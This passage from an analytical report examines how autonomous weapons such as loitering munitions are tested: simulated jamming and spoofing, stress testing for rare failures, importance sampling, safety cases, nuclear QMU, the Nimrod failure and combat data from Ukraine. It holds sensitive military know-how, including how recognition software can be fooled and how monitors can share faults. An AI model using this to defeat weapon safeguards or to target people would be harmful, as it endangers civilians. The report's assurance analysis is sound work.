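They can also draw the virtual bus into the camera's video before the recognition software receives it. This tests whether the software can recognise a bus, but only a drawn one. Shaya's networks had learned to identify vehicles partly from the ground around them, and a network might similarly react to an edge that is too clean or a shadow that falls the wrong way. It might do better or worse on drawn buses than on real ones, and testers have to film real buses to find out which.

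### Jamming without a jammer

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used this kind of test in its CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environments). CODE developed software that lets drones work together when an enemy jams their radios and satellite navigation. The test system, an extension of TACE, flew on RQ-23 TigerShark drones at China Lake, California, in April and May 2017. Two contractors wrote competing versions of the software, and each went through two major test events.

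Scheidt and colleagues simulated the jamming by having a ground computer place a virtual jammer on the map. Whenever a drone came too close to it, a program on board withheld incoming messages from the autonomy software.

False positions were harder to simulate. The onboard program gave the autonomy software a position that drifted further and further from the true one, while the autopilot kept the true position so that the drone stayed safe. With only that change, the drone would still have reached the right place, because the autopilot was steering by the true position. So the program also shifted each command by the same error. If the false position was 200 metres east of the true one and the software ordered a flight to a crossroads, the autopilot would fly to a point 200 metres west of the crossroads, as a drone navigating by the false position would.

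When software feeds a drone false coordinates, the drone actually flies off course, and nearby airliners keep their navigation. But this method does not test the antenna or receiver, and the drift follows a formula that the testers chose.

For the next phase, the team planned to add virtual targets as finished tracks, inserted after the drone's recognition software had run, to avoid the complexity of drawing vehicles into a live picture. The system would also delete a real vehicle from the drone's list of detections once a virtual weapon had "destroyed" it. Inserting targets this way was sensible for a programme about teamwork under jamming, but it leaves recognition errors untested.

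Scheidt and colleagues report that the test system met all its requirements and that the drones operated effectively under simulated jamming. They don't report how many runs there were or how many failed. The flights are good evidence that the method works on a real aircraft, but only weak evidence of how reliable the drones' software was.

### Searching for rare failures

When a simulation picks scenarios at random, most of them are easy. Adaptive stress testing uses a second program to search for conditions that make the weapon fail. This program controls the gusts, the sensor noise and the movements of other vehicles. It learns by reinforcement, with a reward when the weapon fails and a penalty for each unlikely event it used. Aviation researchers developed the method to find near-collisions in simulations of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft.

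Suppose a munition would attack a bus either after a one-in-a-million gust or after three ordinary disturbances in a row, each with a 1 in 10 chance. If the three are independent, their combined chance is 1 in 1,000, so the search will favour that more likely sequence and give engineers a plausible failure to study and repair. The Department of Defense guidebook describes related tools that look for places where the model's behaviour changes sharply, and suggests using them to choose live tests.

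A search of this kind can't tell engineers how often the weapon would fail in the field, because it goes looking for trouble. Importance sampling also goes looking for trouble, but then corrects for it. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in the field and q(x) the probability with which testers pick it. Let I(x) be 1 if the weapon fails in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't. After N simulated scenarios:

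estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Each simulated scenario is scored 1 if it ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is the average of these scores after each is multiplied by the scenario's probability in the field divided by its probability of being sampled in the simulation. The more the testers over-represented a scenario, the less a failure in it counts.

Suppose the munition can fail only when a television van pulls out from behind a building just as the munition loses sight of its target. This happens in 1 of every 1,000 field encounters, and the munition then attacks the van 20 percent of the time. The true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000 encounters.

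If testers simulate 1,000 encounters at field frequencies, they have an 82 percent chance of seeing no failures. They can instead put the van in half of the encounters, and about 100 of those 500 runs will end in an attack on it. Each attack is then weighted by the van's frequency in the field divided by its frequency in the simulation, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002, which matches the true rate. Testers would need about 555,000 runs at field frequencies to get an equally precise estimate.

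The catch is p(x), since nobody knows how often a van will pull out at that moment in a future war. The same 100 failures give very different answers depending on what the testers assume:

| Assumed frequency of the van in the field | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 encounters | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |

The last row is more plausible than it looks, because an enemy who discovers the fault can arrange for vans to appear near radars. Scheidt and colleagues make a similar point about statistical testing in general, arguing that adversaries are likely to watch how an autonomous system behaves and devise responses that statistical methods would not uncover.

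Testers can avoid guessing by reporting the 20 percent directly. A commander who knows that the munition attacks one in five vans in this situation can consider whether vans are likely to be nearby. But the 20 percent is only as accurate as the simulation of the van, and neither method can find a failure that depends on something nobody programmed.

### Validation when the live data are missing

Validation means checking that a simulation matches the real world well enough for a stated use. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) recommends that engineers repeatedly run the model, run a live test, compare the results and improve the model. An official then accredits the simulation for one specific purpose, so approval to predict how tightly a munition turns doesn't cover predicting whom it will attack.

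Even with live data, a simulation can pass this check when it shouldn't. Suppose it predicts that the munition will recognise its target on 90 percent of passes, and the true figure is 70 percent. Testers fly ten live passes. Under a common statistical rule (a one-sided test at the 5 percent level), they would reject the simulation only if the munition recognised the target six times or fewer. The munition has a 65 percent chance of doing better than that, so the simulation would probably pass, although it predicts only a third of the real misses. The simulation guidebook therefore advises programmes to decide first how large an error would matter, and then plan enough tests to detect it.

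When safety limits rule out a live test, engineers have no live results to compare with the simulation. The Department of Defense simulation guidebook accepts that simulations of future threats and complex combat may include much expert supposition. When live data cannot be collected, it says, the evaluation "can of necessity be substantially qualitative". It asks programmes to obtain expert judgements rigorously and record the reasons for them.

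Some of those judgements have solid support. Engineers may have checked the parts of a simulation separately, testing the airframe model against dives at empty ground and the seeker model against passes over parked buses. If the parts affect each other only through well-understood physics, the whole simulation should be reasonably accurate for a dive nobody has flown.

There is less evidence to support models of how people behave. A programmer can model how civilians run from an explosion by studying videos of crowds, but testers cannot check on a range how civilians would run from a particular weapon, or how its software would classify them as they ran. Errors also add up, because a model of a whole mission contains many smaller models, each with its own uncertainty.

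Running a simulation more times reduces statistical uncertainty, which comes from chance, but not knowledge uncertainty, which comes from missing information. If the programmers wrongly assume that civilians always run away from the target, more runs will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

### The F-35 simulator

The Joint Simulation Environment is the best-known case of a simulator filling a gap in live testing. Pilots use it to fly simulated F-35s against the dense air defences that open-air ranges could not reproduce. DOT&E says it made an adequate operational test of the aircraft possible. In September 2023, pilots finished 64 scored missions in the simulator, nearly five years after the formal operational test began.

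Developing the simulator caused part of that delay. The National Academies' *Digital Infrastructure Needs for Operational Testing* (2021) describes the "daunting challenges" of integrating enough simulated threats and friendly supporting systems to represent a real theatre of war. These challenges delayed both the operational test and the decision on full-rate production. The simulator was still in development when the aircraft was well into production, so it came too late to help with the early design.

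This success carries over only partly to autonomous weapons. The simulator had to represent enemy radars and missiles, which obey known physics and which intelligence agencies can study, while human pilots made the decisions. When the test is of a loitering munition over a town, the munition's decisions are under test, and the simulator has to model the civilians. A simulator with people in the cockpits also runs in real time, so it can't complete the thousands or millions of runs that a search for rare failures may need.

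### Dogfights in software and in the air

DARPA's work on air combat shows how a simulation can reveal behaviour that flight safety rules suppress. In August 2020, DARPA held a simulated contest in which a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The program received exact information about its opponent's position and relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, which pilots are not allowed to practise in real aircraft because of the risk of collision.

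AI software later flew the X-62A, a modified F-16. According to DARPA, the aircraft made 21 test flights for the programme between December 2022 and September 2023, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time. The X-62A flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres and building up to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres). The software had to follow safety rules like those human pilots follow in training. Safety pilots on board could switch it off, but DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights.

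The simulation showed how readily such software takes head-on shots when nothing forbids them, which testers could not have learned from the flights alone. They still needed the flights to learn whether AI software could fly a real jet safely. After the first flights, DARPA said it had found some differences from the simulated results but no major problems. It did not say how large the differences were.

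### How wide is the gap?

Engineers call the difference between simulated and real performance the reality gap. The Department of Defense guidebook from September 2025 lists causes, such as real-world uncertainties and interactions that the simulation leaves out, but gives no measurements. No one appears to have published a measurement of the gap for an autonomous weapon in 2025 or 2026, so outsiders can't say whether it is getting smaller. In early 2025 DOT&E described a "critical need" to check simulations against live data.

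Britain has tried to combine simulated and live tests. Over three days in October 2023, ten small and medium-sized firms demonstrated a digital copy of Radnor Range in Wales, together with live trials there. The test bed took account of satellite navigation, weather and terrain. The Ministry of Defence's *Project Zeus* calls the demonstration a success and says that live trials could validate the simulated evidence. It doesn't report how closely the simulated and live results agreed, which a reviewer would want to know.

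Domain randomization is one way to deal with the gap between simulation and reality. Engineers randomly vary the light, colours, weather and layout of a simulated town thousands of times. Software that copes with all these versions is more likely to cope with the real town. But someone has to set the limits of the variation, and a town after a month of shelling may lie outside them.

### Complement or substitute

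The National Academies concluded in 2021 that simulation cannot completely replace physical tests, because engineers will always need real data to ground their models. They also thought simulation was unlikely to reduce the load on test ranges. In their view, a physical test mostly shows whether the weapon worked on that occasion, while a simulation can show how close it came to failing. They recommended identifying which unknowns contribute most to a simulation's uncertainty and choosing live tests to reduce them.

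The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems likewise describes simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement. It also recommends government-owned simulators, so that developers don't evaluate their own systems, and lists overreliance on simulated results as a risk.

A critic can reply that the word "complement" avoids the hardest case. If the live flight test is not allowed, the simulation has nothing to complement and becomes a substitute, whatever the guidebook calls it. The National Academies come close to conceding this when they say that virtual testing may be the only option for certain types of test. They call for new approaches to validation, which have yet to be invented.

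Computer simulations play a leading role in certifying that US nuclear weapons are safe and secure. The National Academies cite this example, which is a strong precedent for trusting simulation further, including for small drones. But the scientists who certify warheads can check their models against more than 1,000 explosive tests that the United States carried out up to 1992, and the physical behaviour of plutonium stays the same. A new autonomous weapon has no such test record, and it faces enemies who adapt.

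### Which dangers simulation covers best

Simulation does best with pursuit beyond the intended area or time, because engineers can measure position, speed, fuel and radio contact on a range and model them well. A simulator can run the whole 40-minute chase that a range fence would cut off after 400 seconds, and testers can check the first 400 seconds against real flights. The simulator can also break the radio link at thousands of slightly different moments, or pass a target along a chain of ten drones. The main weakness is that the enemy's jamming and spoofing may not resemble the simulated kind.

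Finished tracks are fine for testing what a weapon does with a bus it has recognised, but recordings from captive-carry flights are better for measuring how often it fails to recognise one, because every vehicle in them is real. Simulated images are most useful for views that nobody can safely film, such as the last seconds of a dive on a crowded street. Even then, testers should first compare simulated and real images of something similar, such as a dive on a street full of parked cars and dummies.

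Simulation covers escalation worst. In the earlier example of two automatic defences, the number the programmer entered for Red would determine the simulation's result. Like the crisis games, the simulation could suggest how a clash might grow, but not how likely that is.

Such a simulation can still be useful if testers run Blue's system against every plausible Red and report how strongly Red must respond for the exchange to escalate. In the example, Blue answers with 1.2 times the force it receives, so the exchange escalates if Red answers with more than 1/1.2, or about 0.83, times the force it receives. An intelligence analyst could then judge whether the real Red is likely to exceed that threshold. If nobody knows, a commander could keep the system away from Red's forces.

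## Safety cases for conditions that were never tested

Some conditions can't be tested live, so simulations of them can't be checked against live results. The official who decides whether to field a munition still needs reasons to trust it in those conditions, and engineers usually present those reasons in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Defence documents often call it an assurance case.

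### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case divides a top claim into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it. An argument then explains why the evidence is good enough. If the claim is that a munition can turn around within 440 metres, the evidence might be 60 measured turns. The argument would be that those turns included the heaviest load and the strongest wind the army permits.

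The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends this method. It also calls for authors to list "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false, and to answer each one. One defeater for the claim that a munition recognises radar trucks is that it might mistake a television van with a dish on its roof for one. The authors could answer it with captive-carry flights past such vans.

The guidebook lists calculating overall confidence as a difficulty. Suppose a case needs eight supporting claims, and a reviewer is 95 percent sure of each. If the doubts are unrelated, the reviewer should be only about 66 percent sure that all eight are true (0.95^8 ≈ 0.66). The munition might be safe even if one claim is false, but the case would no longer show that it is.

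### A case for a loitering munition

Suppose an army wants to use munitions against radar trucks in a farming district ten kilometres square, in daylight, for up to 40 minutes. The top claim of the safety case is that the munition will not attack a civilian vehicle there. Nobody can prove that this will never happen, so the safety case sets a limit of one wrong attack in 1,000 missions.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Status |
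|---|---|---|
| 1. The software orders a turn before the boundary | Mathematical proof | Analysed |
| 2. The munition turns as tightly as the proof requires | Measured turns | Tested |
| 3. Its position reading is accurate | Flights with clear satellite signals | Tested without jamming, assumed with it |
| 4. It rejects ordinary cars, lorries and buses in level flight | Captive-carry flights | Tested |
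| 5. It still rejects them in a dive | Simulated images | Simulated |
| 6. It breaks off if a bus drives up beside the target | Real drone, virtual bus | Simulated |
| 7. It rejects vehicles in situations nobody could stage, such as a lorry full of fleeing people | Expert opinion | Assumed |
| 8. It meets no more than ten civilian vehicles per mission | Intelligence reports | Assumed |

With ten vehicles per mission, a limit of one wrong attack in 1,000 missions allows one wrong attack per 10,000 vehicles. For claim 4, 30,000 captive-carry passes with no errors could support that rate, but this would leave none of the allowance for dives, navigation errors or the lorry full of people. With 60,000 error-free passes, half the allowance would be left for everything else, and the safety case would still need an argument that the untested situations fit within that half.

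### Proving a limit

A formal proof shows mathematically that software cannot break a stated rule in any situation covered by a model, including situations nobody has tested. Test flights could not establish this, however many were flown. For example, the munition needs about 440 metres to turn, so if the software always starts a full turn at least that far from the boundary, the munition cannot cross it, whatever it is chasing.

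The weak point is the model, which assumes still air in its 440-metre figure. In a wind of 15 metres a second blowing towards the boundary, the munition travels about 670 metres before it starts to come back, so it crosses the boundary by about 230 metres. Engineers can add wind to the model and prove that the rule works up to some maximum wind speed, but the proof then depends on the wind staying below that speed. It also depends on the position reading, which an enemy can falsify.

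Recognition is much harder to cover with a proof, because nobody can define "civilian vehicle" in terms of pixels. Engineers can prove that a network gives the same answer for one particular image if no pixel changes by more than, say, 0.06. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a user can infer little from this about how the network performs in rain. They also cite a successful proof for a network that gives steering advice to prevent drone collisions, but its inputs are a few physical quantities, such as distance and heading, instead of an image.

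Engineers also need full access to the software. *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)* (Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs, 2019) warns that manufacturers' ownership of the code can restrict this access.

### Hazard analysis

The guidebook also includes system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which helps engineers find how accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For each command, they ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or applied for too long. They then work out what could cause each dangerous case.

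Suppose an operator can call off an attack, but the munition cannot pull up in the last three seconds of its dive. The video reaches the operator one second late, the operator needs two seconds to react, and the command takes another second to arrive. If a bus appears less than seven seconds before impact, the operator cannot call off the attack in time. Analysts can find this problem by adding up these times, without a flight test, and engineers can respond by making the munition abort the attack by itself.

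STPA gives no failure rates, and the hazards analysts find are limited by their diagram and their imagination. They would quickly list "munition mistakes a civilian vehicle for a radar truck", but they could not use STPA to discover that the munition mistakes television vans in particular, or how often it does so. A long list of hazards suggests that the analysts were careful, but the safety case still needs evidence that each hazard is under control.

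### Margins and the nuclear precedent

Engineers who cannot test a system at its limit can try to show that it stays well away from that limit. The US nuclear weapons laboratories have a formal method for doing this, called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). The last US explosive nuclear test, Divider, was the country's 1,054th and took place on 23 September 1992 (Hruby, 2022, *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby commemorates the 30th anniversary of the Divider*). The laboratory directors still have to report every year on whether the weapons are safe and reliable, and whether testing needs to resume. The laboratories have used QMU to help answer those questions since 2001, according to the National Academies.

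A thermonuclear weapon explodes in stages, and the first stage must release enough energy to set off the second. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* (2009) shows how scientists compare the two quantities. Let V be the best estimate of the first stage's output at the low end of its range, and T the best estimate of the minimum that the second stage needs. The margin is:

M = V − T

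The uncertainty U is how far the real output might fall below V plus how far the real minimum might lie above T. The confidence ratio is M/U.

Suppose, in invented units, that V is 10 and T is 7, so the margin is 3. If the output might be 1 unit lower than estimated and the minimum 0.5 higher, U is 1.5 and the ratio is 2. In the worst credible case, the first stage delivers 9 units and the second needs 7.5. If scientists knew the minimum only to within 2.5 units, the ratio would fall to about 0.86, and the second stage might need 9.5 units but receive 9. The laboratories want a ratio well above 1 because U is itself an estimate.

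These estimates depend heavily on past nuclear tests. The simulation codes contain four adjustable settings, or "knobs", that stand in for physics nobody fully understands, and scientists set them to match data from underground tests and other experiments. The laboratories also run new experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. They did 34 of these between the start of the moratorium and May 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

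The US nuclear weapons record is encouraging for anyone who wants to certify a weapon without the decisive test. In 2024 the head of the agency that maintains the arsenal said there were "no technical reasons" to resume explosive tests. In NTI's *How the U.S. Maintains Its Nuclear Arsenal*, a former chief scientist of the agency says that modern tools can simulate scenarios "we could never safely test". The National Academies called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) sound and valuable, but found that it relied on expert judgement and that the models lacked some physical effects. In 2009 a senior manager at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, told the National Academies that quantifying uncertainty was still a goal and not yet a reality, though computers have improved a great deal since.

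Testers can use the same ratio for some parts of a munition. Suppose its turn normally ends 300 metres inside the boundary, and wind and navigation errors could reduce that margin by up to 150 metres. M/U is then 2. If an enemy makes the munition appear farther inside the boundary than it is, and this extra error grows by 5 metres every second, it reaches 150 metres after 30 seconds. The errors could then total 300 metres, and the ratio falls to 1.

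Recognition has no such physical quantity. Suppose the software attacks anything that scores above 0.9, and buses normally score 0.2, so the margin is 0.7. U depends on how high an unfamiliar bus could score in smoke. A network can give a wrong answer with a score close to 1, so U is about 0.8 and the ratio of the margin to U is less than 1. The developer could claim a smaller U only with evidence about unfamiliar buses in smoke.

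The laboratories can get such evidence from records of their past test explosions. Autonomous munitions have no comparable archive, and weekly software updates would soon make one out of date.

The nuclear laboratories also have a fallback, because the United States maintains the ability to resume explosive testing within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that President Trump suggested in late 2025 that the country might do so, and that the UN's disarmament chief was still warning against it the following August. If scientists lost confidence in their models, a president could order a test, but nobody will ever order a live attack on civilians to check a munition.

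QMU's distinction between failures in some devices and uncertainty about all of them does carry over to autonomous weapons. The National Academies contrast a stockpile in which 90 percent of the devices work with one in which scientists are 90 percent sure that every device works. Using two devices raises the chance that at least one works to 99 percent in the first stockpile but leaves it at 90 percent in the second. Munitions that run the same software resemble the second stockpile because they share any fault in it. If there is a 1 percent chance that an army's 1,000 munitions share a fault that makes them attack vans, the expected number of faulty munitions is ten, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000. A safety case that reports only the expected number omits the possibility that every munition is faulty.

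### Staying close to the tested conditions

A developer may argue that an untested condition is similar enough to a tested one for the test result to apply, and this is often reasonable. A munition that handles a 9-tonne lorry correctly will probably handle a 10-tonne lorry of the same shape correctly too.

It is hard to decide which conditions count as similar. Shaya's radar network lost most of its accuracy when the scene changed, so it may perform differently on two dusty roads that look the same to a reviewer. The nuclear laboratories have a version of this problem, despite their data. The National Academies found no clear way to judge how close a new case is to past experiments without relying heavily on experts.

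Hawkins and colleagues suggest using statistics during operation to check that inputs stay close to the training data. A munition could stop searching when they don't. This would probably catch snow or thick smoke, but it might miss the television van, because an image of a van on a familiar road in good light closely matches the training data in almost everything but the type of vehicle.

The more cautious argument is that the army will use the weapon only in conditions where it has been tested. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose pedestrian detector has been approved only for daylight. The car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. A munition could likewise be designed not to attack at dusk.

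A light sensor can detect dusk, but no comparable sensor can confirm that a village is empty. Each added restriction also reduces how often the munition can be used. If daylight, dry weather, open ground and clear satellite signals are each present on 70 percent of occasions, and independently, an army can use it only 24 percent of the time. Commanders who bought it for the other 76 percent will press for exceptions. Even so, restricting use is the most honest way to deal with an untested condition, because nobody has to guess how the munition would behave there.

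### Keeping the test limits on in combat

A stronger reply to the central claim is to field the weapon with the same kind of geofence and the same safety monitor it had in testing. The monitor is then part of the weapon rather than test equipment that hides the weapon's behaviour.

Leaving the monitor on in combat answers two of the earlier objections. The tested and fielded versions match, so it no longer matters if the software learned to depend on its monitor. A sortie with a takeover also counts as a complete result, since the monitor would take over in combat too. In the earlier example of 200 sorties with six takeovers, the bare software's violation rate was uncertain because nobody saw how those six would have ended without the monitor. If the monitor stays on, and the aircraft stayed within its limits after every takeover, the combined system has flown 200 sorties without a violation.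 Its violation rate is then at most 1.5 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

The reply is weaker on misidentification. A boundary monitor checks position, height and distance, so it won't stop the munition from attacking a bus inside the permitted area. Keeping the monitor on also doesn't show how the munition would behave around the vans, crowds and hostile crews that were missing from the range.

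The monitor's response also has to be reassessed for combat. On a range, the monitor can send a drone to circle at a safe point, or a termination system can bring the drone down on empty ground. Over a battlefield, the circling drone may be an easy target, and a crash could drop a live warhead on a farmhouse. If engineers change the response to suit combat, they have to test the new one.

#### Jamming

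The Watchdog in the TACE system took over when an aircraft lost its radio link. On a test range with little radio interference, that rule is sensible and seldom used. But if an enemy jams the link on most missions, the rule will end those missions, and a cheap jammer will defeat the weapon. The army will probably remove or relax the rule, so the fielded version will no longer match the tested one.

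Jammed satellite signals are easier to deal with, provided the monitor detects the loss. It can then move the fence inwards as the uncertainty about the munition's position grows. If that uncertainty grows by 2 metres a second, the fence will have moved in by 1,200 metres on each side after ten minutes. In a district 10 kilometres wide, that leaves a width of 7.6 kilometres to search. Developers can test this rule on a range by switching off the receiver. Spoofing is harder to deal with, because the monitor will not shrink the fence if the false position looks normal.

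#### A wider area

Suppose a commander doubles the sides of the district from 10 to 20 kilometres, and the new area includes a town. The geofence works as well as before, but the munition now passes perhaps 500 civilian vehicles per mission instead of ten. At one wrong attack per 10,000 vehicles, expected wrong attacks rise from one in 1,000 missions to one in 20. The assumption about traffic has failed, although the hardware and software are the same.

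Directive 3000.09 already restricts such changes. Engineers could enforce the restriction by making the munition accept only boundaries that carry an approving official's digital signature. Commanders would lose some flexibility, and people may die if the enemy moves before a new boundary is approved. QinetiQ, the British company where Figueiredo and colleagues work, proposes that test-range staff reduce the separation between autonomous and crewed aircraft step by step as confidence grows. An army could widen its approved areas in the same way, with new evidence at each step.

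#### Shared sensors

A monitor adds little protection against a fault it shares with the weapon. Suppose the munition's own boundary check and the monitor each fail on 1 in 100 missions. If the failures are independent, both fail together on 1 in 10,000 missions. But if half of each one's failures come from a satellite receiver that both use, they fail together on at least 1 in 200 missions, which is at least 50 times as often.

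The Watchdog's separate processor protects it from a software crash but not from a bad position reading. A second source of position, such as a downward camera that compares the ground with a stored map, would help. The camera adds weight and cost, and it can fail over snow or a burnt landscape, but it probably won't fail at the same time as the receiver. A safety case that counts the monitor as a second line of defence should list every sensor, power supply and map file that it shares with the first.

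### Safety cases for machine learning

AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, is a way to build a safety case for a component that learned from data. It has six stages:

1. Define the component's role in the system and its safety requirements.
2. Turn these into requirements that developers can measure.
3. Collect suitable data and check it.
4. Train the model.
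5. Have people outside the development team verify it with data the developers have not seen.
6. Install it in the full system and test it there.

For the munition, a measurable requirement might be that the network mistakes no more than 1 in 10,000 civilian vehicles for radar trucks from 600 metres in daylight. In the third stage, engineers would have to notice that their images contained no television vans. At each stage, they write down their assumptions and write part of the argument, so a reviewer can see whether a claim about recognition in a dive depends on real images or simulated ones.

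AMLAS covers only the learned component. It takes the requirements for the whole system as given and leaves their justification to the wider safety case. It also requires evidence that the test environment sufficiently represents the one in which the system will operate, but it does not develop that part of the argument, which is the hardest part for an autonomous weapon. In the last stage, engineers test the complete system "in a controlled setting", possibly with extra controls and monitoring, so the difficulties of range safety apply here too.

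Shadow deployment, another technique in the guidance, may help. Engineers run the new software in the real environment while a different system stays in control. An army could run a munition's recognition software on an unarmed reconnaissance drone over a war zone and record every vehicle the munition would have attacked. This would test the software on real wrecks and families in lorries. But the drone's flight would differ from an attack dive, and nobody below would be reacting to the munition.

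Civilian engineers have published complete safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS, a process that yields 34 items of safety evidence, to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists several newer methods, including AMLAS-r and the BIG-Argument, and adds argument patterns for AI driving software.

No complete safety case for an autonomous weapon appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026. The nearest thing is the Department of Defense guidebook of September 2025, which recommends AMLAS and reprints an example diagram from a 2021 set of templates for autonomous systems. Secrecy is understandable, since a good list of defeaters would also show an adversary how to fool the weapon. But it prevents outside engineers from checking how an armed force has argued that its weapon is safe in untested conditions.

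### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a military safety case involved a crewed aircraft, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance plane that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed this danger.

The manufacturers took nearly four years to write the Nimrod's safety case, at a cost of more than £400,000. According to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) adds that the safety case left 40 percent of the risks open or improperly dealt with, including the fatal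 one. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write the case, and few people there knew it existed.

The Nimrod safety case treated thirty years of flying with a clean record as settling whether the aircraft was safe, the question it was supposed to investigate. A munition's safety case could easily do the same with 30,000 clean passes over ordinary traffic, by starting from the conclusion that the munition is safe, collecting the evidence that agrees, and giving an untested case, such as a lorry full of people, one line near the end. Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review warns that the diagrams engineers use for safety cases can encourage this, because the top box already contains the conclusion. It recommended calling the documents "risk cases" and having the armed services write them, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment.

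Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. The review concluded, in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. This is less reassuring for a munition, because a competent engineer can see that an aircraft's fuel line runs close to a hot pipe, but nobody can find the television van by inspecting a recognition network.

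A defence ministry could pay a second team to argue the opposite, that the munition will attack a civilian vehicle in that district, and give it the same logs, simulator and test hours. If the team finds a case where this happens, engineers have a fault to repair. If it finds none, the safety case should still label the claim about the lorry full of people "assumed".

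## Combat use as evidence

A war zone contains most of the conditions that a safety case can only make assumptions about, including wrecks, fleeing civilians, jammers and crews who shoot back. For this reason, armed forces increasingly treat combat as a source of test data. The data help establish whether a weapon works under attack, but so far they contain very little information about how often it attacks the wrong target.

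### What a war adds

The American company Skydio designed its X2 reconnaissance drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when US forces faced little jamming. Its radio used fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming cut the link in Ukraine in 2022, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The drone had met its requirements, but they did not account for jamming as heavy as Russia's. In 2024, another American company, Shield AI, tested its V-BAT drone in Ukraine, first against seven powerful jammers on a test range and then on a flight deep into contested territory, where it located a Russian air-defence battery.

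Enemies also adapt. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both use inflatable tanks and camouflage, and Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their recognition software on new combat footage. Range staff can copy only decoys that have already appeared in combat.

In July 2025 Brave1, a state-backed Ukrainian defence technology group, opened "Test in Ukraine", a scheme that lets foreign companies test their weapons at the front. Companies send their products, train Ukrainian users online and receive reports, according to FBC News' *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons* (2025). The scheme also includes testing grounds that imitate combat, as Scroll.media's *Test in Ukraine* explains, so a product need not go straight to the front. Mezha's *Dozens of foreign manufacturers of UAVs, laser weapons and missiles* (2025) reports 45 foreign applications, some of them for AI systems.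 Ukraine gets early access to new weapons, and the companies get feedback and can advertise their products as combat-tested, but neither side gains much from publicising a strike on the wrong target.

The United States wants to learn in a similar way. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, planned for October 2027. It would both buy and use weapons so that troops and engineers can "learn, adapt, and rapidly iterate" (Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

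### Which drones choose their own targets

Most AI-guided drones in Ukraine are autonomous only in terminal guidance. An operator finds a truck on the video feed and locks on to it, and the software steers the drone over the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the link. Under the US definition, these drones are semi-autonomous weapons. Their results show how well software follows a target, but not how well it would choose one.

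Armies use such guidance on a large scale. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that it spread to small quadcopters in 2025 and to longer-range drones in 2026. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Rozouvan (2026) cites an unnamed defence source as saying that Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to September 2026, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet can detect and engage targets autonomously, but Rozouvan gives no hit rate and does not say how often a person chose the target.

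Russia's V2U drone can choose its own targets, according to a Ukrainian military intelligence statement quoted in Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025). The drone appears to navigate by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the ground. An operator can also fly it over a mobile phone network, so identifying a drone as a V2U is not enough to tell whether the drone or an operator chose a given target. In May 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who works closely with the military, estimated that Russia was using 30 to 50 V2Us a day while training their software (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025).

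That month Beskrestnov described seven V2Us circling over the village of Velykyi Burluk and then attacking vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market. If the drones did choose these targets, Long War Journal gives two possible explanations. The software may be unable to tell some civilian targets from military ones, or its developers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides use them. The wreckage looks the same in both cases, although a tester would record a recognition failure in the first and a success in the second.

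### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

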